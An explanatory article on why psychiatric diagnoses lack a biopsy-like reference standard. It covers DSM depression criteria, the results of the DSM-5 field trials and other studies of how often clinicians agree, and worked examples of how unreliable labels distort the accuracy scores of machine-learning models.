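# Ground truth in psychiatric machine learning: why diagnoses lack a reference standard like a biopsy

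## How psychiatric diagnoses are made, and what a biopsy supplies that they do not

Psychiatric machine learning uses computer programs that learn from data to detect mental disorders, tell them apart or predict how patients will fare. The data may be brain scans, health records, speech recordings or written text. Researchers have built such models for depression, schizophrenia, autism and many other conditions, and usually report their accuracy. These accuracy figures are harder to interpret than those for a model that detects cancer, because psychiatry has no tissue sample, blood test or scan that settles who has a disorder. Before a program can learn to detect depression, someone must decide who is depressed. That decision comes from a clinician's judgement, a questionnaire, a billing code or some other substitute, and each picks out a somewhat different group of people.

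### How a model learns from labels

Most of these models use supervised learning. The developer collects examples, say a thousand brain scans, and labels each one "depressed" or "not depressed". The label is also called the target. Hedderich and Eickhoff explain in *Machine learning for psychiatry* (2020) that, whatever its design, the program learns a mapping from inputs to targets from a set of labelled observations. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more often.

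The developer then tests the finished model on examples not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels. A model with 80% accuracy matches the labels four times in five, but it is right about patients that often only if the labels are correct. Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth", whether or not they are correct. The reference standard is the method researchers use to decide who has the condition when they score a model or a test. In much of cancer medicine, that method is a biopsy.

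### One tumour, from scan to treatment

Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a suspicious patch. The radiologist can describe its shape and density but cannot say for certain what it is. A doctor removes a small piece with a needle, a laboratory slices and stains it, and a pathologist examines the cells under a microscope. About 1.6 million women in the United States have a breast biopsy each year, and nearly a quarter of the biopsies show invasive cancer, according to *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015).

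A biopsy gives information that is independent of the scan, because the pathologist examines cells and the radiologist examines an image. A model trained on mammograms with labels from biopsies can become more accurate than radiologists, because the tissue shows which was right when they disagree. If the labels came from the radiologists' own opinions, a model that copied them perfectly, mistakes included, would get the best possible score. Biopsy labels still depend partly on the scan, since women whose scans look normal rarely have a biopsy, and cancers that every radiologist missed may never get a label.

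A biopsy also lets a pathologist observe the disease almost directly. Invasive breast cancer consists of malignant cells that have spread into the surrounding tissue, and the pathologist can see those cells in the sample.

The same tissue then helps doctors choose the treatment. Laboratories test it for the oestrogen receptor and for a protein called HER2, because some drugs block oestrogen and others attack HER2. A small sample can misrepresent a tumour, so doctors at San Matteo Hospital in Pavia compared biopsies with the tissue surgeons later removed from the same 923 patients. They reported in *Concordance of immunohistochemistry for predictive and prognostic factors in breast cancer* that the two matched on the oestrogen receptor for 98% of patients, but on HER2 for only 68%.

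Pathologists disagree with one another too. Elmore and colleagues asked 115 of them to read 60 breast biopsies each, one slide per case, and compared their readings with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus 75.3% of the time overall, 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a category of abnormal but not cancerous cells. Elmore and colleagues caution that they chose difficult specimens, so the study probably overstates everyday error. Still, the cells vary continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists decide where to divide them into categories.

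In borderline cases of cancer, as in depression, the ground truth is a panel's opinion. But a pathologist who doubts a colleague's reading can look at the same slide, cut another from the same block of tissue or run a molecular test on that tissue, while a psychiatrist who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can only talk to the patient again on another day.

### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

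Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has felt empty for a month and has stopped seeing friends. In the United States, and in most research, the criteria for diagnosing him come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013, and a 2022 text revision left the depression criteria unchanged (UpToDate, *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode*, 2024).

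The clinician goes through nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing that others can observe, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The man must have at least five of them within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and they must be a change from how he was before. Almost all of the nine count only if they are present nearly every day. Together, his symptoms must cause significant distress or impair his work, social life or another important part of his life.

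The clinician must then decide that no substance or other medical condition caused the symptoms, that a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia does not explain them better, and that the man has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder instead. If a blood test reveals an underactive thyroid, the clinician may attribute the low mood and fatigue to it. A normal result leaves depression possible but does not confirm it.

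Much of psychiatric diagnosis calls for judgement. The clinician has to decide when distress is "clinically significant", and whether a widower's sadness is grief or depression. The DSM-5 text for *Major Depressive Disorder* offers some guidance, since grief tends to come in waves while depressed mood is more persistent. But it leaves the decision to the clinician, who has to consider the patient's history and cultural norms. Itani and Rossignol (2020) point out in *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning* that such descriptive criteria are open to subjective interpretation.

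A psychiatric diagnosis lacks the independent evidence that a biopsy supplies. The clinician relies on what the patient says and how the patient looks, so if a developer trains a model on recordings of diagnostic interviews and takes the labels from those same interviews, the inputs and the labels share one source. A brain scan adds different data, but the label still comes from the interview, which is easier to obtain than the scan. Hedderich and Eickhoff therefore doubt that perfect accuracy against clinical labels is desirable, since a model that achieved it would only replace the interview with an expensive scan.

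Diagnosis is also only loosely linked to treatment. According to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, all 4,041 patients who entered the first stage of STAR\*D, a large American trial of depression treatment, received the same drug, citalopram. Only those who did not improve went on to other treatment. Cearns, Hahn and Baune (2019) similarly describe ordinary practice as "wait and see" in *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry*.

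### Same diagnosis, different symptoms

Two patients can both be diagnosed with major depression without having a symptom in common. One is tearful, cannot sleep, has lost weight, paces the room and feels worthless. The other has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a night, has gained weight, moves and speaks slowly and is always exhausted. Each meets five criteria, but their symptoms do not overlap because three of the criteria (sleep, weight or appetite, and movement) cover opposites, as Fried and Nesse observe in *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (2015).

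There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms of major depression. The diagnosis also requires depressed mood or loss of interest, which rules out 29 of these combinations and leaves 227. The number grows if insomnia and oversleeping are counted separately.

In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Fried and Nesse examined the symptoms that 3,703 STAR\*D outpatients reported at the start of treatment and counted 1,030 distinct symptom profiles. Nearly half of these profiles (501) belonged to a single person each, and the most common one accounted for only 1.8% of patients. They concluded that these results call into question whether major depression is one specific syndrome. Their method treated each symptom as simply present or absent, and medicines for other illnesses may have affected some patients' symptoms.

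Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, measured how often each symptom combination occurs, using questionnaire answers from 46,259 people with depression. The ten most common combinations covered 55.4% of them. In *The many faces of mental disorders*, a review of the study, the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, called Fried and Nesse's strong conclusion unwarranted. Interviews give similar results. According to *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of the 227 possible combinations among patients who had a structured interview, and nine combinations covered 40% of the patients.

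The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Spiller and colleagues used a questionnaire that combines insomnia and oversleeping into one item, so the two patients above would look more alike in their data than they are. Even so, almost half of the people in that sample fell outside the ten most common symptom combinations. The patients a developer finds labeled "depressed" include a fairly common group with many symptoms, plus many others with rarer combinations who resemble one another much less.

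That mixture affects what a model learns. Hedderich and Eickhoff give the example of a training set in which many of the depressed patients had a traumatic childhood. A model might learn to detect traces of the trauma in the brain and then classify a depressed person without such a history as healthy.

### Why no laboratory test settles the matter

Laboratories can test for HIV because a virus defines the infection. No known lesion or mechanism defines the psychiatric diagnoses in the DSM, which Hedderich and Eickhoff describe as conventions for grouping symptoms.

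The lack of a reference standard makes a test hard to find as well as hard to check. Researchers look for a biological marker of depression by comparing people with and without the diagnosis, so any flaws in the diagnosis affect their results. If the diagnosis groups several conditions together, a perfect marker for one of them will look like a mediocre marker for depression. Inflammation may be an example. Fried and Nesse report that fewer than half of people diagnosed with depression have raised inflammatory markers. This could mean that inflammation matters little, or equally that it matters a great deal in a minority whom the DSM does not separate from the rest.

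When the third edition of the DSM came out in 1980, its preamble predicted that researchers would find biological markers for most diagnoses before the fourth edition. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association was still proposing how to include them. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes plans to give biomarkers a place alongside the diagnosis and eventually to move towards biologically grounded categories, as Alzheimer's researchers already have. The candidate biomarkers include genetic profiles, blood markers of inflammation and patterns of brain activity. None is yet valid for routine use, according to *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

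Diagnoses can be judged by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated assessments of the same person agree, and validity is how well an assessment captures the condition it is meant to capture. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. For example, two clinicians who diagnosed depression in everyone who cried would agree perfectly but often be wrong.

The best-known proposal for establishing validity without a laboratory test came from the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), they set out five phases, and Kendell and Jablensky, in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, spell out what most of them involve:

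1. Clinical description: the symptoms, who tends to have them and what typically sets them off.
2. Laboratory studies, in a broad sense that takes in psychological testing, radiology and the results of autopsies.
3. Separation from other disorders: rules that exclude patients who may have a different illness.
4. Follow-up studies, which show among other things whether the diagnosis stays the same over the years.
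5. Family studies, which show whether the disorder runs in families.

Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor prognosis from patients with a good one, and they concluded, without needing a laboratory finding, that the second group had a different illness rather than a mild form of the same one. The phases were also meant to correct one another, so that a surprising result in a family study, for instance, could lead researchers to revise the clinical description.

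The results since then have been disappointing. According to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, no laboratory abnormality is specific to any psychiatric disorder, patients commonly meet the criteria for several disorders at once, diagnoses often change over time, and members of a single family may have a wide variety of disorders. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* calls the failure of the DSM categories to meet the Robins and Guze standards "the great shock of the past forty years".

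The five phases are useful for checking a training set. The usual label, a diagnosis made on one day, covers only description and exclusion. Follow-up is the only other evidence that a developer could obtain for almost any patient, and it mainly takes time.

### The usual training targets

The simplest target is the diagnosis that a treating clinician gave. It draws on everything the clinician noticed, and on that clinician's habits too.

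A structured interview reduces the influence of the interviewer's habits by fixing the questions and the rules for scoring the answers. The best-known example is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). Structured interviews make interviewers more consistent, but the evidence is still the patient's own account. Some studies go further and use a best-estimate diagnosis, for which experts combine interviews, records and relatives' reports, often over months or years.

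The PHQ-9 is a self-report questionnaire that asks how often each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression has bothered the patient in the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27, and researchers often treat 10 or more as probable depression. But someone who scores 2 each on sleep, fatigue, appetite, concentration and restlessness, as the parent of a newborn might, reaches 10 without low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which the DSM requires for a diagnosis of major depression.

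Clinicians use the Hamilton scale, the usual measure in antidepressant trials, to score the severity of depression after an interview. The scale gives a lot of weight to bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, which Fried and Nesse note resemble the side effects of antidepressants. A drug can therefore improve a patient's mood while its side effects raise part of the score.

Record codes are the diagnoses that clinics enter in health records for billing and administration. They are inexpensive to collect and exist for millions of people, but a person who never sought help has no code, and a clinic may enter a code to justify a test or a prescription.

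Treatment response differs because it records what happened after treatment began, commonly whether the Hamilton score fell by half. This information did not exist when the model made its prediction, and it is directly relevant to choosing a treatment. But it has the flaws of the scale, and some of the patients who improved would have improved without treatment. Treatment response is arguably also evidence that a diagnosis is valid. *Rationale and design of the ... randomized AGENDA trial* mentions that later psychiatrists added it to Robins and Guze's list as a sixth phase.

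### The numbers that describe agreement and accuracy

Kappa measures how far two assessments agree beyond what chance would give. Say two clinicians each see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. They agree on 20 patients who have it and 60 who do not, which makes 80% agreement. If each had handed out 30 diagnoses at random, they would still have agreed on about 58% of patients (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

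(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most for rare conditions. If two clinicians each diagnosed 10 of 100 patients, with no overlap, they would still agree on 80% of patients, but kappa would be about −0.11.

In the Swedish study *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, pathologists' three readings of 405 breast tumours had an average kappa of 0.92 for the oestrogen receptor and 0.58 for tumour grade, a more subjective rating of how abnormal the cells look. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed less well on major depression than the pathologists did on tumour grade.

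Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 20 of 100 people are depressed according to the reference standard. A test flags 16 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 8 of the other 80 and clears 72, so its specificity is 90%. Its accuracy is 88%, but a test that cleared everybody would have an accuracy of 80%. All these figures assume that the reference standard is correct. If 5 of the 8 people counted as false positives were depressed but missed by the interviewer, the test is more accurate than the figures indicate.

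Many models give each person a score instead of a yes or no. For these models, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two depressed people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without depression score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each depressed person with each person without depression gives six pairs. The depressed person scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

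A high AUC can also come from a mistake in testing. Cearns and colleagues simulated data on 500 people, with 3,000 measurements each, only 10 of which were related to the outcome. Their model reached an AUC of 0.9989 when they selected the most promising measurements using all 500 people, including those they would later test on, but only 0.5023 when they left the test cases out of that selection.

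## The DSM-5 field trials: how often two clinicians agree

Psychiatrists have known for decades that a diagnosis can depend on who makes it. The best-known demonstration, described in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), is the US–UK Diagnostic Project of about fifty years ago. American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. The same patient could be diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York and manic depression in London. The editors of DSM-III (1980) responded with explicit criteria for each disorder, so that all clinicians would diagnose it the same way.

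Before it published DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association measured how well clinicians agreed when they used such criteria on ordinary patients.

### Two clinicians, one patient

The field trials ran from December 2010 to October 2011 at eleven academic centres, seven treating adults and four treating children. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. Intake or treating clinicians first recorded the current DSM-IV diagnoses of every patient who came to the clinic. The researchers then sampled patients from each diagnostic group, took extra patients from the rarer groups, and weighted the results to match the clinic's actual mix of patients.

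Clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of these patients returned for a second interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later. Patients had little time to recover or fall ill between interviews, so a change in diagnosis usually meant that the clinicians had disagreed or that the patient had told them different things.

The 279 interviewers included psychiatrists, trainees, psychologists and social workers. They had not met the patients before and did not know the screening diagnosis or the other interviewer's conclusions. They interviewed in their usual way, without a script, then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. Their training took about four hours, roughly what any clinician could expect once the manual came out. The trials also included patients with several disorders or a confusing presentation, whom earlier trials had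 often left out.

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. For 23 diagnoses they had enough patients to estimate kappa with reasonable precision. These are the adult figures for six of them:

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites | Label in the trial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | very good |
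| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | good |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only | questionable |

Children and adolescents gave a similar picture. Autism reached 0.69, while major depression came out at 0.28 again.

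Clarke and colleagues interpret kappa in these trials as the chance that the second clinician gives a diagnosis when the first did, minus the chance that the second gives it when the first did not. At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression and kappa was 0.25. These figures imply that the second clinician diagnosed depression about 52% of the time when the first had, and about 27% of the time when the first had not. For PTSD at the same site, the corresponding figures are 82% and 13%.

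In Houston, 57 patients whom the clinic's screening clinicians had identified as having major depression completed both interviews. Only 28 of them, about half, received that diagnosis from at least one of the two interviewers. Some may have improved since screening. Still, labels from the clinic's files and labels from the trial interviews would have given a developer noticeably different groups to train on.

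### Why depression did so badly

The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the low figure. Regier and colleagues point to comorbidity, meaning that one patient meets the criteria for several disorders at once. Only a minority of the Houston patients had a single, "pure" diagnosis. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, poor sleep, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician records PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder. Another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and records only that, so the two disagree on the other three diagnoses.

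That explanation fits Houston, but it fits San Antonio less well. The trial there did not test PTSD, and agreement on depression was lower than at any other site, at 0.13. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the trials, offers a second reason. The criteria for major depression cover a very wide range of people, from severely disabled patients to many in the general population who never seek treatment. Clinicians have to draw a line somewhere in the milder part of that range, and the criteria don't specify exactly where.

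The editorial also reports that when adult patients rated their own depressive symptoms twice, the two ratings agreed at above 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa. Patients were much more consistent with themselves than clinicians were with one another. This is a point in favour of questionnaire labels, although a patient who misreads a question the same way both times will also look consistent.

Each interviewer spoke with the patient once and had little information from relatives or old records. By the editorial's rough estimate, this would be enough for a reliable main diagnosis in about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice. Major depression is one of the two conditions the editorial lists for the remaining third. The trials did not measure how much agreement improves when one clinician follows a patient over months.

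### What counts as good agreement

How good these results look depends on the scale used to judge them. In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reviewed earlier studies of psychiatric diagnosis and considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. Regier and colleagues called kappas from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good" and those from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". On their scale, 14 of the 23 diagnoses were good or very good, but only dementia had a kappa above 0.7. Schizophrenia had a kappa of 0.46 in the field trials, which Regier and colleagues rated "good", but 0.57 in the 1974 review, which found the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis unsatisfactory.

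Before the results were out, the statistician Helena Chmura Kraemer, who helped to design the trials, published a commentary with several colleagues on how much agreement to expect. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) summarise and attack it in their letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*. Kraemer and colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be "acceptable", though this last range had been relabelled "questionable" by the time the trials were published. They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a standard that the rest of medicine does not meet. When two doctors separately checked the inner eyelid for anaemia, kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60. It was 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and as low as 0.07 for findings on a pelvic examination.

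Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied that three such studies do not set a standard, and that the researchers behind the skin study had themselves called the agreement poor. They added that 0.6 was achievable, because the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 when two clinicians saw the same patient separately.

The comparison with DSM-III is weaker evidence of a decline in agreement than it seems. The DSM-III kappa of 0.66 covered broad classes of disorder, and agreeing that a patient has some kind of mood disorder is easier than agreeing on major depression. Regier and colleagues add that many diagnoses in the DSM-III trials had fewer than six patients, and that nobody calculated how uncertain the kappas were. The DSM-IV trials used carefully chosen patients and highly trained interviewers, which also raises kappa. Some of the apparent decline since 1980 therefore comes from a more demanding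 test.

Kraemer's medical comparisons are fair to psychiatrists, who seem to be about as consistent as other doctors relying on physical examination. They are less reassuring for anyone who needs labels to train a model. A doctor who suspects anaemia from a pale eyelid can order a blood count, and a developer building an anaemia detector would use that count as the label. Depression has no equivalent test, so the clinician's impression is the final diagnosis.

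### Other ways of asking the question

Unscripted interviews might explain the disagreement, in which case structured interviews such as the SCID should do better. In a review published in May 2026, Weiyi Xie of McMaster University and colleagues pooled 46 studies, with 8,146 participants, in which people went through a standardised diagnostic interview more than once (HealthDay, 2026). Kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders. Among mental disorders it ranged from 0.55 for non-affective psychoses (those that don't arise from a mood disorder, such as schizophrenia) to 0.74 for bipolar disorders.

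A fixed script seems to help, but a good deal of disagreement remains. Laura Duncan, the senior author, suggested the interviews work better for conditions with clearer behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, she also said researchers should reconsider treating them as a "gold standard".

In 2025, Boberg and colleagues replaced the interview with written cases, which they gave to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries across Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. The list came from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, which all 19 countries officially use. Doctors given the same case read the same information, so they could not disagree because a patient changed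 the story or an interviewer forgot a question.

Agreement was still modest. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 13%. Boberg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works when many raters each see only a few cases, and it comes out the same way:

(0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48

Experience made no significant difference. Doctors with more than fifteen years in the field agreed with one another no better than beginners did.

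Boberg and colleagues also compared the doctors' answers with a best-estimate diagnosis for each case, which senior psychiatrists had reached by consensus. The doctors matched it 66% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between cases. It was 94% for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% for depression, but 37%, 43% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases.

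### Why the figures do not line up

Studies disagree about which diagnoses are most reliable. Depression had one of the worst kappas in the field trials but was one of the easiest cases for Boberg's doctors. PTSD was among the most reliable diagnoses in the trials but ranked last, at 0.60, in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025), which pooled 93 studies. Psychotic disorders reached 0.70 in that analysis, while Xie's team found them the least reliable of the mental disorders.

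Much of the difference in agreement between studies comes from what each design allows to vary. Two clinicians can disagree because the patient said different things on different days, because they asked different questions, or because they drew different conclusions from the same answers. The field trials allowed all three. Repeated structured interviews hold the questions nearly constant, but the patient can still answer differently. When two clinicians rate the same recorded interview, as in many inter-rater studies, or the same written case, only their conclusions can differ.

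Psychosis may be an example. A patient who describes hearing voices in one interview may deny them a week later, out of mistrust or because the voices have faded. Two raters watching a recording of the first interview would both hear about the voices, so agreement would be higher in inter-rater studies than in studies that repeat the interview. The two pooled figures differ in that direction, but neither team tested this explanation.

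By that logic, Boberg's written cases should have produced the highest agreement of all, and Boberg and colleagues do argue that their alpha of 0.48 is probably close to an upper bound for everyday practice. That seems too strong, because the figure depends heavily on which nine cases they wrote. Four were schizophrenia-spectrum cases, on which the doctors matched the reference diagnosis only about 43% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the bipolar, depression and OCD cases combined. A different selection would have changed alpha a lot in either direction. The doctors also had to choose one diagnosis from a list of 30, whereas most kappas measure agreement on whether a single disorder is present.

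The choice of patients matters just as much in the clinic. Boberg's depression case was fairly typical, whereas the trial clinicians had to identify depression among patients who often had three other conditions. Both PTSD sites in the field trials treated veterans, and nearly half of the patients there had the disorder. Clinicians at such places know PTSD well, and kappa tends to be higher when a condition is neither very rare nor nearly universal. Kappa could also vary widely between sites. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although both sites used the same manual and training.

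The reliability of a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or depression depends on the method and the group of patients. In Xie's review, 93% of the variation among the reliability estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and in Di Forti's review, the share for psychotic disorders was 97%. The most useful estimate for a developer is from the setting where the labels were made, if anyone has measured reliability there.

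The diagnosis can also change with the interview method. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) compared structured interviews with ordinary clinical interviews of the same patients. Across 13 studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, the two methods agreed with a kappa of only 0.41. The researchers chose these disorders because psychiatrists around the world broadly share a concept of them, so they expected agreement on other diagnoses to be lower. Trials and brain-imaging studies mostly use structured interviews, while health records contain diagnoses from ordinary clinical interviews.

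### Disagreement with a pattern

The wrong answers to each of Boberg's cases were concentrated on one or two of the 30 diagnoses on the list, whereas random mistakes would have been scattered across it. In the first schizophrenia case, 41% of doctors diagnosed OCD and 37% schizophrenia. In the second, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. In the third, 54% chose schizophrenia and 25% bipolar disorder. In the case of schizotypal disorder, a milder condition related to schizophrenia, 21% of answers were autism.

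Doctors often mistook schizophrenia for OCD, but 92% of those who read the OCD case recognised it. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors focused on the most striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. In ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence over OCD when both seem to fit, but the doctors applied that rule unevenly. The survey did not tell them to work through the criteria, so it measured how they normally diagnose patients, which is also how most diagnoses in health records are made.

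These answers are not necessarily errors, because the best-estimate diagnosis is also an opinion. Boberg and colleagues describe it as an informed point of comparison, not a definitive ground truth. In the first two cases, the doctors' most common answer differed from the panel's. Majority vote, a common way to settle disagreements among annotators, would have labelled one case OCD and the other personality disorder. Adding a thousand more doctors would not have helped, because their opinions lean in the same direction.

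American and British psychiatrists in the 1970s also disagreed consistently in one direction. Random disagreement adds noise to a model's training data and makes its scores harder to interpret, but a model can learn a consistent bias. A model trained on cases like Boberg's could learn to diagnose OCD in any patient with prominent obsessions, whatever else is going on, and it would score well against labels from doctors who think the same way.

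### Agreement on the wrong thing

Regier and colleagues treat reliability as a first requirement, because patients whose diagnosis depends on who interviews them are unlikely to share a cause or respond similarly to a treatment. High agreement does not make a diagnosis valid, though. Two clinicians who diagnosed depression in everyone who cried would agree with each other but would often be wrong.

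Major neurocognitive disorder had the highest agreement in the trials (0.78), but it is a broad category that the DSM-5 committees made by merging several older diagnoses. It includes dementia from Alzheimer's disease, from damaged blood vessels and from Lewy bodies (abnormal protein deposits in brain cells). Clinicians could agree that a patient had the disorder without agreeing on which disease caused it. Autism spectrum disorder, which also merged earlier diagnoses, scored well too. Widening a category tends to raise agreement because it removes some of the distinctions that clinicians argue about, but the people in it may then have less in common.

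Structured interviews carry the same risk. If every interviewer asked the same questions about depression and scored the answers identically, kappa would approach 1, but the two patients from the previous section who had no symptom in common would still receive the same diagnosis. Determining whether they have the same illness requires the follow-up, family and treatment evidence that Robins and Guze and their successors asked for. The field trials collected none of this evidence because they were designed to measure agreement.

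## Scoring a model against an unreliable diagnosis: a worked example

A developer who scores a model against a clinician's diagnoses counts the clinician's mistakes against the model, unless the model makes the same mistakes. An invented clinic, where the true diagnoses are known, shows how much this can distort a score.

### A thousand patients

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are ill. The clinician whose diagnoses serve as the reference standard has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, which gives these numbers:

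| | Clinician diagnoses the illness | Clinician does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not ill | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The clinician is right about 240 + 630 = 870 patients, or 87%.

Suppose a developer has built a model that is always right. It agrees with the clinician on those 870 patients, so its measured accuracy is 87%. The other 130 patients are counted as the model's errors, although the clinician made them. The model flags 240 of the 310 patients whom the clinician diagnosed, an apparent sensitivity of 77%, and clears 630 of the 690 whom the clinician cleared, an apparent specificity of 91%.

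A second model copies the clinician's diagnosis for every patient. It scores 100% on all three measures but is right 87% of the time, so a developer who compared the two models' scores would choose the worse model.

A second clinician is as good as the first, and the two make their errors independently, so a patient who misleads one is no more likely than similar patients to mislead the other. Both diagnose the illness in 199 patients (192 of them ill), and neither diagnoses it in 579 (567 of them well). They agree on 778 patients, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 572:

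(0.778 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.48

The DSM-5 field trials rated a kappa of that size "good". If the developer used the second clinician as the human benchmark, the copying model would appear 22 percentage points more accurate than that clinician, although the two are equally accurate.

Models with the same true accuracy can score differently against the same diagnoses. A model with the clinician's sensitivity and specificity scores 100% if it errs on the same 130 patients as the clinician. If its errors are independent of the clinician's, it scores 78%, as the second clinician did. If it errs on 130 different patients, it scores 74%, and its apparent sensitivity drops to 58%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases of this kind for models scored against labels from a language model, and treats the difference between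 them as the error that imperfect labels alone could cause.

Changing the reference can also change a real score substantially. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who read medical images without AI help matched the original labels 60.4% of the time. They matched an independent radiologist standard, limited to 27 unambiguous cases, 78.4% of the time. But 21 of those 27 cases had the same answer, so a reader who always gave that answer would have scored 77.8%. After a correction for that imbalance, the readers' accuracy was 76.4%, still well above the original figure.

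### From agreement to accuracy

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, give a short formula for the effect of wrong labels on a model's score:

measured accuracy = k × true accuracy + (1 − k)/2

It applies to a test in which half the people are patients and the clinician's mistakes fall at random. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of people whom the clinician mislabels. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens in a × (1 − e) of cases. It also matches when both are wrong, in (1 − a) × e of cases, because with only two possible answers two wrong answers must be the same. Adding these gives:

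measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

Writing k for 1 − 2e turns this into Schnack and Kahn's formula.

The quantity k is the kappa between clinician and truth, which is their agreement corrected for chance. With two groups of equal size, guessing is right half the time, so k = (1 − e − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 − 2e.

Nobody can measure k directly, since that would require knowing the true diagnoses, but reliability studies measure the kappa between two clinicians. If the clinicians' errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of (1 − 2e)², which is k squared, so k is the square root of the kappa between clinicians.

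Schnack and Kahn describe (1 − k)/2 as the share of people whom the experts mislabel, but some of the kappas they cite measure agreement between clinicians in the DSM-5 trials. For a kappa between two clinicians, (1 − k)/2 is the share of people on whom they disagree. When mistakes are rare, that is almost twice the share that each clinician mislabels.

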